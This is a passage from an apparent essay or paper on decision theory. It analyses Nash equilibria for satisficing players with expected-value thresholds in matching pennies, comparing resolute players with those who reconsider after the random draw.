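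It can violate the third condition. In *matching pennies*, Row wins 1 if the choices match, Column wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Suppose Row has a threshold of 0.7. If Column plays heads with probability 0.69, Row can win with probability at most 0.69, so no reply is satisfactory and all replies, including always playing tails, are equally good. At exactly 0.7, always playing heads becomes satisfactory and is the only best reply. Always playing tails is therefore a best reply at every point in the sequence 0.69, 0.699, 0.6999, ... but not at its limit, 0.7.

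This jump comes from the satisficer's violation of closed-set continuity, and it can occur only if the player sometimes has no satisfactory reply. In matching pennies, each player always has an action that wins at least half the time, so if the thresholds are 0.5 or lower, the jump does not occur and the standard proof applies.

### Why equilibria still exist

A different argument works at any threshold. If all the players maximize expected value, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which each player's strategy has the highest expected value available against the others' strategies.

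If satisficers with the same utilities replace the maximizers and play the same strategies, those strategies are still in equilibrium. If any of a player's strategies is satisfactory, the one it is playing is too, because it has the highest expected value. If none is, the player is indifferent among them. Either way, the player does not strictly prefer to switch. This holds for any number of players, even if their thresholds differ.

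The satisficers also carry out these mixed strategies, even if they reconsider after the draw. Every action the draw might select has the same expected value, because otherwise a maximizer could raise its expected value by dropping the worse ones. The selected action therefore always has the highest expected value available, and the satisficer never strictly prefers an action with the same or a lower expected value.

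This proof uses the fact that the satisficer's ranking is a coarser version of the maximizer's. It does not use betweenness, monotonicity or continuity for the satisficer. Its only fixed-point argument is Nash's, for the game between maximizers.

One can also repair the fixed-point proof for satisficers by using the agent that averages first and then caps the result at t. When some reply is satisfactory, this agent has the same best replies as the satisficer. When none is, it accepts only the replies with the highest expected value, whereas the satisficer accepts every reply. The standard proof applies to this agent because the capped average is continuous and the agent's best replies form convex sets. Its equilibria are also equilibria for satisficers, since each of its best replies is a best reply for them.

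Dekel and colleagues also discuss Karni and Safra's proposal that players consider only mixed strategies they will carry out. To guarantee an equilibrium under this rule, Dekel and colleagues assume both quasi-concavity and quasi-convexity. The satisficer has both properties, but its best replies can still jump, as the strategy of always playing tails does in the example above. An equilibrium again exists because the satisficers carry out the maximizers' equilibrium.

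### Many equilibria in matching pennies

For maximizers, matching pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins. To find the equilibria for satisficers, let Row play heads with probability p and Column with probability q. The choices match with probability

m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Row's expected value is m, the probability that the players match, and Column's is 1 − m. Suppose both have a threshold of 0.3. Since each player always has a satisfactory reply, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each player expects at least 0.3, which happens when m is from 0.3 to 0.7. About 77 per cent of all possible pairs (p, q) meet this condition.

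For example, Row might always play heads while Column plays heads half the time. Each wins half the time, which is satisfactory. But when Column's draw selects heads, playing heads is certain to lose and switching to tails is certain to win. If Column reconsiders after the draw, it switches to tails and wins every time. Row then gets 0 and wants to change its strategy too, so the original strategies are no longer an equilibrium.

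A resolute Column would follow the draw. Because it had an even chance of drawing tails and winning 1, its threshold after drawing heads is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a certain 0 is acceptable.

If both players judge afresh, they carry out their strategies only if every action they might draw is satisfactory. With a threshold of 0.3, this leaves the equilibria in which both p and q are between 0.3 and 0.7. The number of equilibria depends on the threshold:

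| Threshold for both players | All equilibria | Equilibria that both carry out when judging afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | m is from 0.3 to 0.7 | p and q are both from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 | at least one player tosses a fair coin | both players toss fair coins |
| 0.7 | p and q are both strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 | the same |

In the last row, neither player has a satisfactory reply, so each is indifferent among all its replies. The equilibria for a threshold of 0.3 exist because both players already reach the threshold, and those for 0.7 exist because neither can reach it by changing its own strategy.

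The distinction between the two right-hand columns also affects Crawford's interpretation of mixed strategies as beliefs. For a maximizer, every action in an equilibrium mixture is a best reply on its own, so an observer can suppose that the player has settled on one of them and that only the opponent is uncertain. For satisficers, this works only in the equilibria they would carry out when judging afresh. When Row always plays heads, Column could not settle on heads in advance, because heads is satisfactory only as part of a random draw.

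Dekel and colleagues also consider players who don't multiply out the probabilities of the two draws. Such a player replaces the lottery that follows the first draw with its certainty equivalent, so it can matter whose draw the player treats as first. If players treat their own draw as first, every game has an equilibrium and they carry out their strategies. If they treat the opponent's draw as first, their best replies form a convex set in every game only if they maximize expected utility.

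These results assume continuity and strict monotonicity, and the satisficer's lotteries have no unique certainty equivalents. But the order of the draws would matter to a satisficer that judged whether its prospects were satisfactory after the first draw. In the example, if Column treats its own draw as first, heads leads to an unsatisfactory result and tails to a satisfactory one. If it treats Row's choice as first, Row always chooses heads, which leaves Column with an even chance of winning, and that is satisfactory. A satisficer that calculates the expected value of the whole game gets 0.5 in either order.

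Having so many equilibria can leave the satisficer worse off if its opponent is a maximizer. Suppose Row is a satisficer with a threshold of 0.3 and plays heads 70 per cent of the time, while Column maximizes and always plays tails. Column wins 70 per cent of the time and Row wins 30 per cent, which just meets Row's threshold. Row could win every time by always playing tails, but does not strictly prefer to do so.

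Reevaluating its choice after the draw protects Row in this case. When the draw selects heads, Row sees that it is certain to lose and switches to tails. Row would carry out only the equilibria in which it tosses a fair coin and Column plays heads with any probability from 0.3 to 0.7. Row wins half the time in all of them.

The large number of equilibria also makes it hard to predict how satisficers will respond to a change in the payoffs. Suppose Row's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 2, and Column's payoffs stay the same. If both players are maximizers, Row's strategy does not change, but Column now plays heads only a third of the time, because Row would otherwise always choose heads. Crawford finds that betweenness, without independence, is enough to preserve the direction of such changes when players have smooth preferences and both randomize in equilibrium. If both players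 are satisficers with thresholds of 0.3, tossing fair coins is still an equilibrium after the prize rises. Row now expects 0.75 and Column still expects 0.5, so neither has a reason to change strategy.
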